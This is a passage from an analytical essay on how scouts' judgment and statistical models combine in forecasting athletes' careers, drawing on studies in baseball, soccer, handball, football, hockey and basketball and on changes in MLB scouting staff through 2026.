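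Clubs could answer much of this question now, because they have private scouting grades on thousands of players, the accompanying model forecasts and records of the careers that followed. They have no reason to publish, since a club that knew exactly how much its scouts added would have an advantage over the others. The public tests mostly compare writers with models that lack much of the clubs' data. Clubs have both better scouting and better models, so it isn't clear whether their scouts would add more or less than the writers do.

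### Players with little data, and players with much

A Bayesian forecast is a neat way to think about how the balance should change as a player's record grows. It starts from a prior, which is the best guess before seeing any results, and moves away from it as results come in. An ordinary projection model in effect uses the average player as its starting point. A club with scouts can use their grade instead, converted into expected performance. In its simplest form the forecast is

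**(k × scout's estimate + n × player's record) / (k + n)**

where *n* is the number of times the player has batted and *k* is the number of times at bat that the scout's grade is worth as evidence. If *k* were 400, a number chosen only for illustration, the scout would supply 80% of the forecast after 100 times at bat and 20% after 1,600. Nobody has to decide when to stop listening to the scout. OOPSY does have to decide, and its developer admits that the abrupt switch from fielding grades to tracking data is convenient rather than ideal.

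The hard part is finding *k*, which depends on how good the scouts are and how much the record means. A record from the bottom of the minors means very little. In the data Chandler and Stevens used, 857 of the hitters played in Rookie ball, the lowest level, and only 47 established themselves in the majors. The usual measures of hitting, such as batting average and slugging, were useful in Double-A and Triple-A but of very little use below that. They found no statistic that predicted success strongly at every level.

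For players with little data, scouts plus a model clearly do better than a model alone, because the model often can't project these players at all. A club that drafted strictly from KATOH's rankings would have chosen from fewer than half of the available players, according to FanGraphs' *Archive for Projections*, because Mitchell could only project those who had played regularly at the colleges he had data for. OOPSY's 2026 list leaves out anyone with fewer than 50 professional times at bat or batters faced. But complementarity also requires beating scouts alone, and none of the tests shows that adding a model improves scouts' judgment of an 18-year-old. Witt's college walks suggest that a model can help when a player has a college record.

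The case for combining scouts and statistics is strongest for players in the upper minors, who have enough of a record for the model to make a serious forecast but are still new enough for scouts to know things that aren't in the statistics. Baseball America's better-informed list beat PECOTA's, Mitchell's projections improved when he added the rankings, and the unfashionable players PECOTA rated highly did well enough to suggest that scouts could learn from the model. The only figure, 15%, is for the comparison with statistics alone. It comes from one year's lists, and people combined the scouting and statistics in their heads.

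None of these tests covers established major leaguers. These players have several full seasons on record, and cameras and radar measure much of what a scout would look for, so a scout's grade has less to add. Scouts may still notice an injury or a changed swing before it shows up in the statistics, but the public evidence that this improves forecasts for established players consists of examples like Tzu-Wei Lin's new swing. Nobody has counted how often a scout saw a new swing that made no difference.

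## Do soccer, basketball, hockey and American football show the same?

A study of Swiss teenage soccer players compared people alone, data alone and the two together, which no baseball test did. That makes it the most direct test in any of these sports of whether human judgment and data complement each other. But the study was small, and studies of Dutch soccer scouts are less encouraging.

### Coaches and measurements in Swiss youth soccer

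Sieghartsleitner, Zuber and colleagues (2019), in *Science or Coaches' Eye?*, followed 117 boys who played in under-14 teams in the 2012–13 season. Fifteen club coaches rated how well each boy was playing in matches, on a scale from 0 to 100. The boys also took motor tests of endurance, jumping, sprinting, agility, dribbling, passing and juggling. Questionnaires asked about their motivation, their hours of practice and play up to the age of 12, and how much time, money and importance their families gave to soccer. The researchers also estimated each boy's physical maturity. Five years later, they counted 20 of the 117 as professionals because they were playing in one of Switzerland's top three leagues or had been called up to the under-19 national team.

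They then fitted five formulas to predict who the 20 would be. They compared the formulas by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen future professional scores higher than a randomly chosen boy who didn't make it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. They also set a cut-off score for each formula and counted the boys above it.

| Information in the formula | AUC | 95% interval | Boys above the cut-off | Future professionals among them |
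|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor tests | 0.71 | 0.58–0.84 | 40 | 14 |
| Coach's rating | 0.82 | 0.74–0.90 | 52 | 19 |
| All measurements, without the coach | 0.85 | 0.76–0.94 | 34 | 17 |
| Coach's rating and motor tests | 0.88 | 0.81–0.95 | 47 | 19 |
| Coach's rating and all measurements | 0.93 | 0.87–0.98 | 30 | 18 |

The full combination beat both the coaches and the measurements, as complementarity requires. Its lead over the measurements alone was 0.08. The reported test statistic implies that the true lead could be anything from about 0.01 to 0.15. The more common practice of adding only motor tests to a coach's opinion raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.88, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. (The researchers called their full combination "holistic" because it covers many sides of a player, but it is a mechanical combination.)

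The 0.93 for everything together is probably too high. The researchers chose the weights to fit these 117 boys, scored the formula on the same boys, and described no check on other players. Seven weights are a lot to estimate from 20 professionals. The coaches' rating doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every rating by the same weight leaves the boys in the same order. So the coaches' 0.82 is a fair score, but the 0.85 for the measurements is probably too high as well. With a new group of boys, the coaches might well have beaten the measurements, and the combination's lead over the coaches would probably have been smaller.

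The coaches had advantages over scouts. They knew the boys well, so their ratings of how a boy played may have included what they knew about his family and training. Coaches also help decide who moves up, which makes a high rating partly self-fulfilling, much as an early draft pick can be in baseball. But the researchers asked the coaches only how well the boys were playing at the time, and any forecast came from the formula.

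Boys who did better on the general fitness tests were less likely to turn professional, and this association was much stronger once the formula included the coach's rating. A boy one standard deviation fitter than another, with the same rating and everything else equal, had about a ninth of the odds of becoming a professional. Sieghartsleitner and colleagues had not expected this and thought that differences in physical maturity might partly explain it. One possible explanation is that coaches gave boys credit for being fast and strong for their age, and the negative weight on fitness partly corrected for that. If two 13-year-olds play equally well and one is much less athletic, he is presumably better in some other way. This would be a useful correction to human judgment, but with only 20 professionals in the sample it could also be chance, so clubs should not start favoring less athletic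 boys because of it.

The counts in the table also depend on how many boys succeed. A forecast that nobody would become a professional would have been right about 97 of the 117 boys, or 83%. The coach's rating was right about 71% and the full combination about 88%. Bergkamp, Niessen and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Issues in Soccer Talent Identification Research*, named this dependence on the base rate as one of four common problems in soccer research. One German study they listed tested roughly 14,200 under-12 players, 89 of whom later became professionals. If the Swiss formula had worked just as well there, catching 90% of the future professionals and wrongly selecting 12% of the others, it would have selected about 1,800 boys. About 80 of them, fewer than one in twenty, would have been future professionals, compared with 18 out of 30 in Switzerland.

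### Dutch scouts and the trouble with structure

Psychologists at the University of Groningen have studied soccer scouts more closely than anyone else. They began with good reason to expect more structure to help scouts, because in other fields people usually judge more accurately when they rate each quality separately and then combine the ratings by a rule.

In the survey *How soccer scouts identify talented players*, 69% of 125 Dutch scouts said they always or very frequently rate each attribute separately. But 68% said they usually base the final verdict on their overall impression, and only 41% said they usually add up the separate ratings. Half the scouts watched children under 12, yet these scouts thought, on average, that future professionals could not be reliably spotted before age 13.6.

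In *Examining the reliability and predictive validity of performance assessments*, Bergkamp, Meijer and colleagues (2022) had 96 coaches and scouts rate adult players on video, with and without a structured form, and combine the ratings both in their heads and by a rule. They then compared the ratings with the players' later market values. Contrary to their expectations, the unstructured overall rating predicted market value best, though by a tiny margin. With every method, the judges agreed poorly with each other, and their ratings had only a small to moderate correlation with later value.

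A later field test at a Dutch professional academy helps explain this. Sixteen scouts watched a live match between under-13 teams and rated 23 players on seven items, such as technique, positioning and defensive duels. They rated each player's current performance and then his potential, meaning how well he would play in two years. For both, the scouts also gave an overall score, and the researchers calculated a second one by averaging the seven items.

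The scouts agreed moderately about current performance and poorly about potential. The measure of agreement was the share of variation in scores that came from real differences between players rather than differences between scouts or chance. It was 0.61 for current performance, while for potential it was 0.37 when scouts gave the overall score themselves and 0.42 when the researchers averaged the item scores. These figures are rough because there were so few players, and the 95% interval for the 0.37 runs from 0.05 to 0.62.

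Averaging the items made so little difference because scouts gave similar ratings on all of them. Correlations between pairs of the seven items averaged 0.70 for current performance and 0.77 for potential. If a scout likes a player and rates him highly on everything, the average of the seven ratings mostly reflects that one impression. Ratings of potential were also strongly correlated with ratings of current performance (0.81), so scouts made little distinction between how good a player was and how good he could become.

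Poor agreement limits how accurate a scout can be. In standard test theory, a rating's correlation with the outcome cannot be higher than the square root of its reliability. For one scout's rating of potential, with a reliability of 0.37, the ceiling is about 0.61, even if scouts are looking for exactly the right things. The usual way to raise the ceiling is to average several independent ratings. If *k* scouts each have reliability *r*, their average has a reliability of

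**k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)**

Three scouts at 0.37 each would together reach 0.64, slightly better than one scout's rating of current performance. This is a good reason to send several scouts to see the same teenager and have each file a report before they talk. Doing so would not correct a mistake they all share, such as overrating boys who have grown early.

### Scouts against laypeople

*Can Soccer Scouts Identify Talent Better Than Laypeople?* (Stroemer, 2024), a master's thesis from Groningen, compared 18 scouts from the professional club FC Groningen with 50 laypeople, mostly acquaintances and amateur players. Everyone rated how valuable the same 50 central defenders were, based on profiles with scores for tackling, interceptions, sprinting speed and game insight. Stroemer then correlated each person's ratings with the players' market values.

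The scouts' average correlation was 0.61 and the laypeople's was 0.65. The best possible weighted sum of the four scores reached 0.77. Averaging the ratings of three random laypeople gave 0.68, which is higher than the typical scout's correlation.

A standard equation from the psychology of judgment shows where the scouts lost accuracy. Leaving out a small term for any insight that a weighted sum misses, it is

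**accuracy = quality of weights × predictability × consistency**

Quality of weights is the correlation between a formula using the judge's average weights and the best formula. Predictability is how well the best formula predicts, and consistency is how closely the judge sticks to the same weights from one player to the next. Multiplying the three gives the scouts an accuracy of 0.87 × 0.77 × 0.92, or about 0.62. Perfect consistency would have raised it to 0.67, and Stroemer got the same result by replacing each scout with a formula that used the scout's own average weights. The remaining gap, from 0.67 to 0.77, came from giving the four skills the wrong weights. The laypeople were slightly less consistent than the scouts but chose better weights.

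The term omitted from the equation would be positive if scouts noticed valuable combinations of skills that a weighted sum misses. The figure used to calculate it averaged −0.04 for the scouts and was zero for the laypeople.

This result is evidence against the idea that experience teaches scouts to combine numbers well, but it reveals little about scouting. The judges never saw anyone play, and they had nothing to forecast, because the skill scores and market values both came from the same database for the FIFA video games. The researchers had also removed players whose value did not fit the four scores, so the test included no defenders worth far more than their scores would predict, the kind of player a club hopes its scouts will find.

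### Why the soccer results differ

Unsurprisingly, people contributed most in the studies where they knew the players best. The Swiss coaches had worked with the boys, the scouts at the Dutch academy had 25 minutes with two players at a time, and Stroemer's scouts had four numbers.

A handball study suggests that coaches can watch players closely and still predict their success less accurately than a formula. In *Long-Term Prognostic Validity of Talent Selections*, Schorer, Rienhoff and colleagues (2017) checked which of 68 players had succeeded ten years after coaches watched them at training camps. By Stroemer's account, national coaches classified 79.3% of the players correctly, regional coaches and laypeople 75.8%, and novices 72.4%, although the laypeople and novices had seen only video clips. A formula based on motor tests classified 85.2% correctly. The coaches also had those test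 results, and they went on to train the players they chose, which should have helped their predictions come true. But the gap between the national coaches and the novices amounts to five players at most, and the researchers did not test whether any of the differences could be due to chance.

Ten years is also a long time for a forecast about a teenager. The coaches in Switzerland forecast five years, which their players spent partly in the same system under similar coaches, and Stroemer's judges assessed only the present. Longer forecasts should be harder for both people and formulas, but no study has had the same judges forecast the same players over different periods, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

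The way the studies combined their information probably matters more. A formula can improve on a person by applying the same weights every time, by using better weights, or by including information the person lacked. The Dutch tests of structured rating had almost none of these advantages, because they averaged several ratings that one scout had formed from the same few minutes of play. The Swiss formula based its weights on how the boys' careers turned out, and it added information from questionnaires and tests that the coach's rating did not fully contain. In the full combination, family support had the strongest positive weight after the coach's rating. Technical skill, which coaches can see, added little once their rating was included.

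So the Dutch results don't contradict the Swiss one. A club that gives its scouts a longer form and averages the ratings would probably gain little. It could gain more by combining a single overall grade from each scout with information from another source.

### What draft picks show about American football

In American football, the evidence comes from the draft, where clubs' choices are public and can be judged against the players' later careers. National Football League (NFL) clubs choose mostly from college players, whom they have watched in games and put through physical tests. Each pick is an overall judgment based on this information, made by people with a great deal of money at stake.

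In *The Loser's Curse* (2013), Cade Massey and Richard Thaler compared each NFL draft pick with the next player drafted at the same position, such as the third and fourth quarterbacks taken in a year. The earlier pick started more games 52% of the time. In the first round, where clubs do the most research, the figure was 56%.

Two neighbours on a well-made list should be close in ability, so even an excellent forecaster would often get their order wrong. The 52% therefore doesn't prove that football scouts know nothing. Players taken in the first round do far better on average than players taken in the last.

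The value clubs place on early picks, as shown by their trades, is harder to defend. At the going rate, the first pick in the draft traded for about five picks from early in the second round. Massey and Thaler worked out what players at each point in the draft contributed and subtracted what they were paid. By this measure, the first pick was worth less than one early in the second round, because top picks were better players, but not by enough to justify their much higher pay. Clubs were also impatient, accepting terms equivalent to an interest rate of over 100% a year when they gave up a pick in next year's draft to get one now.

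A new labour agreement in 2011 cut the salaries of top picks, so calculating their value today would give a different result, but the 52% figure does not depend on salaries. Clubs paid as if they could tell the best player from the second best, and they mostly couldn't. They were too confident in their forecasts, a mistake that even a club that ranks players as well as possible can make.

This evidence can't separate the contribution of scouts from that of statistics, because the clubs had both. It is still relevant to overrides, because a club that trades up for one player is backing its own judgment of him against everyone else's. The record suggests that clubs give up much more in these trades than their judgment justifies.

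### Hockey and basketball

Hockey provides a closer test of combining scouts' judgment with a model. The National Hockey League's (NHL) scouting bureau, Central Scouting, publishes rankings of the players available in each draft. The statistician Michael Schuckers combined these rankings in a formula with players' scoring records in junior and other leagues and basic facts such as height and weight. In *Draft by Numbers* (2016), he reported that the formula's ranking predicted players' later NHL games and ice time better than the order in which clubs had drafted them.

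The clubs had Central Scouting's list and the same statistics as the formula, plus reports from their own scouts. The formula still did better, which suggests that the clubs combined their information badly. But the formula used the scouts' ranks, so Schuckers's result favours mechanical over holistic combination and is not an argument for doing without scouts. Measuring how much the scouts contributed would require comparing the formula with a version that left out their ranks.

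In basketball, Kevin Pelton of ESPN published two projections for each draft prospect, one based on statistics alone and one that also used the player's place in ESPN's scouting-based rankings. KATOH and KATOH+ in baseball have the same design, and both pairs leave open how much the scouts' rankings improve accuracy.

There is better evidence that basketball clubs misread the statistics they already have. Berri, Brook and Fenn's *From College to the Pros* (2011) compared what got college players drafted early with what predicted their productivity as professionals. Scoring a lot of points helped a player's draft position much more than it should have. So did reaching the Final Four, the last stage of the national college tournament, although it did not predict a better professional career. Stroemer measured the same fault in the soccer scouts, who were fairly consistent but weighted what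 they knew wrongly.

### Does better measurement leave people less to add?

The sports differ in how much of a young player's performance has been measured before a club must decide whether to sign the player, and in how closely the junior game resembles the professional one.

| Sport | Usual age at the decision | What the records capture | Likeness to the professional game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer academies | Often under 14 | Very little beyond tests | Low, with most of puberty still to come |
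| Hockey | About 18 | Goals, assists and some ice time | Moderate, and it varies by league |
| Basketball | About 19 to 22 | Most actions with the ball, less of defence | Fairly high for college players |
| American football | About 21 to 23 | A lot for quarterbacks, little for linemen | Fairly high, though tactics differ |
| Baseball | 16 to 22 | Nearly every pitch in college and the minors | Low for teenagers, high in the upper minors |

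If human judgment matters most where measurement is poor, the gain from adding it should be largest at the top of this table. The clearest published gain does come from youth soccer. But the studies differ across sports in their questions and measures of success, so comparing their results proves very little. No public test in American football has added scouts' judgment to a model.

The Swiss study offers a better comparison because it added the same coaches' ratings to a small set of measurements and to a larger one. Adding the ratings to motor tests alone raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.88, a gain of 0.17. Adding them to all the measurements raised it from 0.85 to 0.93, a gain of 0.08. At first sight, the coaches' ratings contributed about half as much when the other measurements were better.

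That overstates the change, because a formula that already scores 0.85 has less room to improve. The researchers also reported a statistic that, unlike the AUC, has no fixed maximum. It measures how much better each formula fits the boys' careers than giving every boy the same chance. Adding the coaches' judgment raised this statistic by 26.8 points when the formula had only motor tests and by 22.0 points when it had all the other data. By this measure, the richer data reduced the coaches' contribution by less than a fifth. With only 20 professionals, even that difference could be due to chance.

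The content of the new measurements matters more than their number. Without the coach's rating in the formula, a boy whose technical skills were one standard deviation better had three times the odds of becoming a professional. With the rating included, he had 1.4 times the odds, which was no longer distinguishable from no effect, presumably because the coaches had already noticed who could control a ball. The weight on family support did not fall. New data therefore probably reduce the value of adding human judgment most when they measure what people already see, as cameras tracking every touch in youth matches would.

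## How were scouting departments rebuilt?

Professional baseball installed measuring equipment long before youth soccer did. The Ringer reported in 2019 that TrackMan, a radar system that records the speed, spin and path of the ball, was running in nearly every minor-league park and at 54 top-level colleges. Clubs' scouting staffs grew for most of the period in which this equipment spread, which suggests that clubs did not see it as a replacement for people.

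### Headcounts from 1989 to 2026

The longest series comes from Baseball America's *Scouting Staffs Aren’t Disappearing, At Least Yet*, which is based on the staff each club listed in the magazine's annual directory. The figures are averages per major-league club, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Role | 1989 | 1999 | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur scouts | 23 | 21 | 21 | 24 |
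| International scouts | 3 | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| Pro scouts | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Directors and assistant directors | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Special assistants | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| All scouting staff | 30 | 33 | 44 | 63 |

The average club had twice as many people in scouting in 2019 as in 1989, but only one more amateur scout. The biggest increase was in international scouts, who look for young players in countries the draft doesn't cover. Two clubs listed 20 or more of them in 2009, and 13 did in 2019. Much of the growth came from clubs looking at players they had previously ignored, so it doesn't show that clubs trusted scouts' opinions of draft prospects more.

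The pandemic interrupted the growth. In 2020 major league teams each played 60 games instead of 162 and the minor leagues played none, so clubs lost much of their revenue. According to Baseball America's *Scouting Industry Endures Most Brutal Offseason In Recent Memory*, clubs employed 1,909 scouts in 2019 and 1,756 in 2021, a fall of 8%. Seven clubs accounted for 112 of the lost jobs. The Angels and the Mariners each cut 23 and the Cubs cut 20, while Pittsburgh added 17. The 2021 total was still well above the 1,332 scouts employed in 2009, and only four clubs had fewer scouts than in that year.

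For the latest count, from October 2026, Baseball America used the clubs' media guides for that season. Gray (2026) summarized the results in *The Cincinnati Reds scouting staff is larger than most in MLB*. The 29 clubs with complete listings averaged 68 people, from 39 at the Minnesota Twins to 109 at the Yankees. That average would be a record, but the count includes executives and other front-office staff, and it may define that group more broadly than the 2019 count did. Five more such people per club would account for the whole rise since 2019. The count is therefore good evidence that scouting departments haven't collapsed, but only weak evidence that they are larger than ever.

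Small differences in definition can change these numbers a lot, so it isn't safe to compare a club's total from one source with its total from another. The Ringer, which left out directors and administrative staff, counted 48 scouts at Cincinnati in 2019. Baseball America counted more than 75 there in 2021, though Cincinnati was not among the few clubs that had grown in between.

### Which jobs grew and which shrank

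Clubs mostly hired both scouts and statisticians, although Michael Lewis had expected them to replace scouts with statisticians. The Ringer found that the typical club added about ten scouts between 2009 and 2016, while its analytics staff also grew quickly. Departments for research and for player development (training players the club already has) later grew faster than scouting.

In November 2026, Zack Scott, a former general manager of the New York Mets, counted 881 analysts, data scientists, engineers and their managers across the 30 MLB clubs, or about 29 per club (Hoornstra, 2026, *MLB's least analytically oriented front office is a 'Moneyball' shocker*). The Athletics, the club Lewis wrote about, had the fewest, with 11. Hoornstra thought a staff of that size would probably have ranked first in 2002. Scott counted only in-house staff, so his totals may understate how much analysis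 is done for clubs that buy it from outside companies.

The scouts most clearly replaced were advance scouts, who watch a club's next opponents and report on how to play against them. By 2019 almost every club used statistics and video instead. But their disappearance has little bearing on whether scouts can forecast careers, because advance scouts help a team prepare for next week's games.

The average number of pro scouts per club rose from two to 11 by 2019. The evidence of a decline since then comes from particular clubs and from scouts themselves rather than from a league-wide count. Pro scouts evaluate professional players, for whom the data are best. A club can get video of every pitch a Double-A pitcher throws, along with its speed and spin, without sending a scout. Some clubs still think sending one is worthwhile, and Cincinnati listed 17 pro scouts in 2026.

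Clubs have also begun to cut cross-checkers in amateur scouting. Baseball America reported that at least three large-market clubs reduced these roles in the winter of 2024–25, and that others left them unfilled when a veteran went elsewhere. A model may not make up for the lost second opinion. The Dutch academy study suggested that averaging several scouts' ratings of a teenager makes the result more reliable. A club that stops sending a second scout loses some of that reliability, but only if that scout had been forming an independent opinion.

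The area scout's job has changed too. Veterans complained to Baseball America that clubs increasingly treat it as "low-level information gathering" and hire younger, cheaper people to do it. One respondent said area scouts now put more effort into collecting information and less into identifying and evaluating players. In terms of the three ways of combining people and models, these clubs have moved from asking scouts for a verdict towards asking them for inputs.

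Some scouts retrained. Carl Moesche had scouted for about three decades when he lost his job at the league's central scouting bureau in 2016, two years before it closed. He took an online course in baseball analytics, and the Boston Red Sox hired him in 2017 to cover the Northwest, which he credited partly to the course. Clubs also recruited scouts from the websites that had supplied many of their analysts, so the two professions are less distinct than their job titles.

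### Houston dismisses its pro scouts

The Houston Astros went much further than any other club. In August 2017 they told at least eight scouts that they would not renew their contracts. MLB.com's *Astros make structural changes in scouting* (2017) named four pro scouts and four amateur scouts among them. Jeff Luhnow, the general manager, said the club was "reconfiguring" the department and that its staff would stay roughly the same size or grow.

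The Houston Astros rebuilt their department with far fewer traditional scouts. By The Ringer's count, they had 52 full-time scouts in 2016 and 18 in 2019, fewer than half as many as any other club. The cuts fell heavily on pro scouts, advance scouts, special assignment scouts and special assistants. Baseball America counted 42 Astros employees in those roles in 2009 and three in 2019.

Luhnow could still have argued that other people were doing the work. The club sent video technicians around the minor leagues with high-speed cameras. They sent the footage to Houston, where software checked it for details such as a pitcher's grip or a flaw in his delivery. A small group of "scouting analysts" then combined the video with statistics and other records to judge each player. They didn't travel, so they could cover many more players than a scout in the stands.

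So Houston replaced one form of human judgment with another, since the scouting analysts decided what to make of the video. The club gave up the scout's presence at the ballpark and, with it, some of the independence of the scout's opinion, because the analyst saw the data and the player together. A scouting analyst who already knows a pitcher's spin rate is in much the same position as the scouts who all gave Carter Stewart's curveball a 70.

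The Astros kept some scouts for amateur and international players because tracking equipment covered those players less completely. The team often sent its amateur scouts to see players whose data looked interesting. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but the scouts rarely see players the model has overlooked, so they are poor at catching its omissions.

Former Astros scouts told The Ringer that they resented how the club had described the cuts and thought it would miss details of technique and makeup, but some respected the results. Other clubs competed to hire Houston's staff in the winter of 2018–19. None had copied the whole arrangement by then, and one former Astros scout thought they were waiting to see how it went.

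The Astros fired Luhnow in January 2020 over a scheme to steal opponents' signs, not over his scouting methods. His successor, James Click, came from the Tampa Bay Rays, who also relied heavily on data. Even so, according to MLB Trade Rumors, Click worked hard in his last year to restore some of the scouting resources the club had lost. In January 2023 the owner replaced him with Dana Brown, who had run scouting for the Atlanta Braves.

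This recovery was small at first. Houston had only four more scouts in 2021 than in 2019, though most clubs were cutting theirs in that period, and it still had 43 fewer than in 2009. One scout in Baseball America's survey said the Astros had learned that scouts were "too important to go away from". The club may have learned this, but its general manager also changed twice and its owner became more involved in decisions, so it may have changed its mind without finding any evidence that the analysts' forecasts were worse.

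### Cubs, Twins and Pirates

More clubs reduced their pro scouting from 2024. By that November, the Cubs had cut their pro scouting department to seven employees as they turned to analytics and video. Citing The Athletic, McDonald (2025) described this in *Twins Make Cuts To Scouting Department* as part of a league-wide trend. In September 2025, the Twins eliminated four of their five pro scouting jobs.

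Although the Twins had also been sending scouts to fewer games and using more video, they reportedly made the dismissals for financial reasons. The club had lost its regional television contract after 2024, was carrying more than $425 million in debt, and had just traded away several well-paid players.

In 2026, the Twins ranked last in scouting by a wide margin. They had 27 people in analytics, one below the league average and 17th among the 30 clubs, according to Twins Daily's *The Twins’ Biggest Organizational Weakness Might Be Scouting* (2026). This looks more like a club saving money in several places than one shifting it from scouts to models because models worked better.

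The Pittsburgh Pirates made a different kind of change by choosing a director of amateur scouting with a background in analytics. The position was vacant throughout the 2026 draft cycle, when assistant general manager Kevan Graves led the work. In October the club gave the job to Justin Newman, who had joined in 2017 as a baseball informatics intern and spent most of the next seven years as a quantitative analyst. Doyle (2026) first reported the appointment in *What are the Pittsburgh Pirates getting in Justin Newman?*, and *Pirates Have New Leader for 2027 MLB Draft* (Pittsburgh Pirates On SI, 2026) added that Newman had played a large part in building the club's draft model.

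Newman, who now organizes the Pirates' amateur scouts, comes from the group that built the model their reports compete with, or feed. That could help the club combine the reports with the model, because Newman presumably knows where the model performs badly. It could also leave the scouts with nobody senior who will argue their side. The club had asked to interview eight outside candidates before choosing Newman, and it added more scouts than any other club between 2019 and 2021, so the appointment doesn't look like an attempt to save money by closing the scouting department. This is only one case, though, and Baltimore moved one of the best-known analysts in the other direction, or at least sideways. *Sig Mejdal will no longer oversee Orioles' analytics department* (Kostka, 2026) reported that Mejdal would take charge of emerging technologies instead.

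### What 27 scouts told Baseball America

Baseball America's survey from the winter of 2024–25 is the best source on how scouts themselves saw these changes, but only 27 responded, out of a profession of well over a thousand. Most of the respondents were scouts of amateur players. Participation was voluntary, so scouts with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey also asked scouts how secure they felt with their current team, which left out those who had already lost their jobs.

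Twelve respondents were concerned about their job security, five of them extremely, while twelve were not concerned and three were in between. Respondents were much more pessimistic about the profession. Eighteen had little or no confidence in the future of scouting, and only one had a lot.

They also thought their own clubs listened to them more than their comments might suggest. Asked how much value the club placed on their reports, 22 of the 27 said a reasonable amount or more. One scout wrote that "area scouts drive the train". The scout whose club drafts in the model's order was at the other extreme. Another scout made a much older complaint, unrelated to computers, that decision makers gave more weight to cross-checkers' reports than to area scouts' reports.

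These answers don't show how much a report changes the final ranking. A scout can see that the club asks for grades and whom it drafts, but probably can't see how much weight the formula gives the grades. A club might value the reports highly as data while giving hardly any weight to the scouts' opinions.

The survey also asked which clubs were friendliest to scouts, and which were best and worst at identifying talent. Respondents could name several clubs. The table shows the votes for some clubs that did notably well or badly.

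| Club | Most scout-friendly (26 voters) | Least scout-friendly (26) | Best at identifying talent (24) | Worst at identifying talent (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgers | 21 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Padres | 19 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Rockies | 13 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Rays | 9 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| White Sox | 7 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Brewers | 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Orioles | 0 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Guardians | 0 | 13 | 3 | 4 |

The Dodgers and the Padres came first and second on both favorable lists. These rankings don't establish that clubs find better players when they treat scouts well. Scouts have an obvious reason to think so, the Dodgers had just won the World Series, and they can afford to do almost everything well.

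The scouts distinguished between clubs that were friendly to scouts and clubs that were good at identifying talent. Half of them called the Rockies scout-friendly, but a third of those who answered the question on talent ranked the Rockies among the worst at identifying it. The Orioles got no votes for friendliness and seven for identifying talent. When asked what separated good clubs from bad ones, many respondents said the good ones blended scouting with data. That is consistent with the view that scouts and models work better together, but the respondents' jobs depend on that blend, so they would probably have said this anyway.

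A club's reputation among scouts was also a poor guide to how many it employs. Twelve of the 26 voters named Milwaukee among the least friendly clubs, yet it tied for tenth in scouting staff in Baseball America's 2026 count. It also tied for second in Scott's count of analysts.

### Age and salary

Baseball America reported that many of the people who lost their jobs in the pandemic were older, more experienced and therefore expensive. The White Sox let Dave Yoakum go in his 29th season with the club, and the Red Sox dismissed Brad Sloan, who had been a scout for 40 years.

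Clubs also refilled some of the scouting jobs they cut. The Conversation, citing USA Today, reported that clubs laid off about 20% of scouts in 2020, but Baseball America's total fell by only 8% between 2019 and 2021. If the two figures cover roughly the same group, clubs later filled more than half of the vacancies, with either the same people or new ones. Headcount would not change if a club replaced a 60-year-old scout with a 25-year-old at half the salary.

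In June 2023, 17 former scouts sued Major League Baseball for age discrimination. They alleged that the league and its clubs had deliberately kept older scouts from getting work after the pandemic. The Conversation reported the claim but no outcome.

The cuts don't by themselves show that older scouts were less accurate, because clubs could have made them without measuring anyone's accuracy. If clubs dismissed experienced scouts to save money, they were choosing cheaper judgment, perhaps without checking whether it was worse. If they thought older scouts would not use data, they were guessing about a whole age group, and one scout in the survey called that guess unfair.

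### Soccer clubs started from a different place

Soccer clubs used to employ few data staff, and the main change has been to hire more. Arsenal bought StatDNA, an American soccer analytics company, in 2012. That same year, Liverpool hired Ian Graham, a physicist by training, to set up a research department, whose best-known work was on transfers of established players. Manchester United appointed its first director of data science in 2021.

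These are individual appointments, so we can't tell from them whether soccer clubs now employ more or fewer scouts. But they resemble what baseball clubs did before 2019, when they hired analysts and kept their scouts. Soccer's analysts also started with the players who had the longest records. An academy choosing between 12-year-olds has much less data for a model to use, so it has a much stronger reason to keep sending scouts to watch them.

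### Why did clubs cut?

Scouts most fear that better models explain the cuts, and the pattern of cuts partly supports this. Clubs first reduced in-person coverage at the levels of the game where they had the most data, and they expanded international scouting, where they had the least. Houston cut its pro scouts while it was winning and had plenty of money coming in, so neither a lack of money nor panic over results explains its decision.

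Cheap video would produce almost the same pattern, however, because the parks with tracking equipment also tend to have cameras. A club that replaces scouts with a model has decided that human judgment adds too little to justify its cost, whereas a club that moves its scouts from the stands to a screen still wants their judgment but thinks they can form it without travelling. The Cubs and the Twins both moved towards video, and Houston's scouting analysts used it too, so at least some of the cuts reflected a belief that people could watch players more cheaply. One scout in the survey thought that video and data had mainly given clubs a justification for budget cuts.

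Lost revenue best explains the timing of the fall in scout numbers between 2019 and 2021, because revenue stopped suddenly in 2020 without any sudden improvement in models. If the 2026 count is even roughly comparable with the earlier ones, clubs hired scouts again when revenue returned, which they would not have done if they had learned during the pandemic that they could manage without them. Money was also the reported reason for the Twins' cuts in 2025, although that shortage was specific to the club rather than league-wide.

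The league as a whole added scouts in the years when clubs built their analytics departments, and Tampa Bay and Milwaukee had large departments of both kinds in 2026. Houston is an exception that fits well with the idea that clubs fired scouts to pay for analysts. Headcounts don't include salaries, so clubs may still have paid for their engineers partly by hiring cheaper scouts, but no public figures settle whether they did.

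Clubs also had less to scout after the league shortened the draft to 20 rounds and reduced the number of minor-league teams. One scout told Baseball America that anyone paying attention could see what would follow. Clubs that choose fewer players need fewer scouts, regardless of how good those scouts are.

My ranking of these would differ by period.

Houston cut scouts in 2017 mainly because it trusted data and video. The cuts in 2020 and 2021 were mainly due to lost revenue, while the cuts to pro scouts since 2024 were probably due to cheap video combined with pressure to save money.

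### What a headcount can't show

A club decides whether to employ a scout by comparing the value of the work with its cost, and accuracy is only part of that value. Suppose, for illustration, that a pro scout costs $150,000 a year including travel, and that the club would pay $8 million for one extra win. The scout would then cover the cost by adding one win every 53 years.

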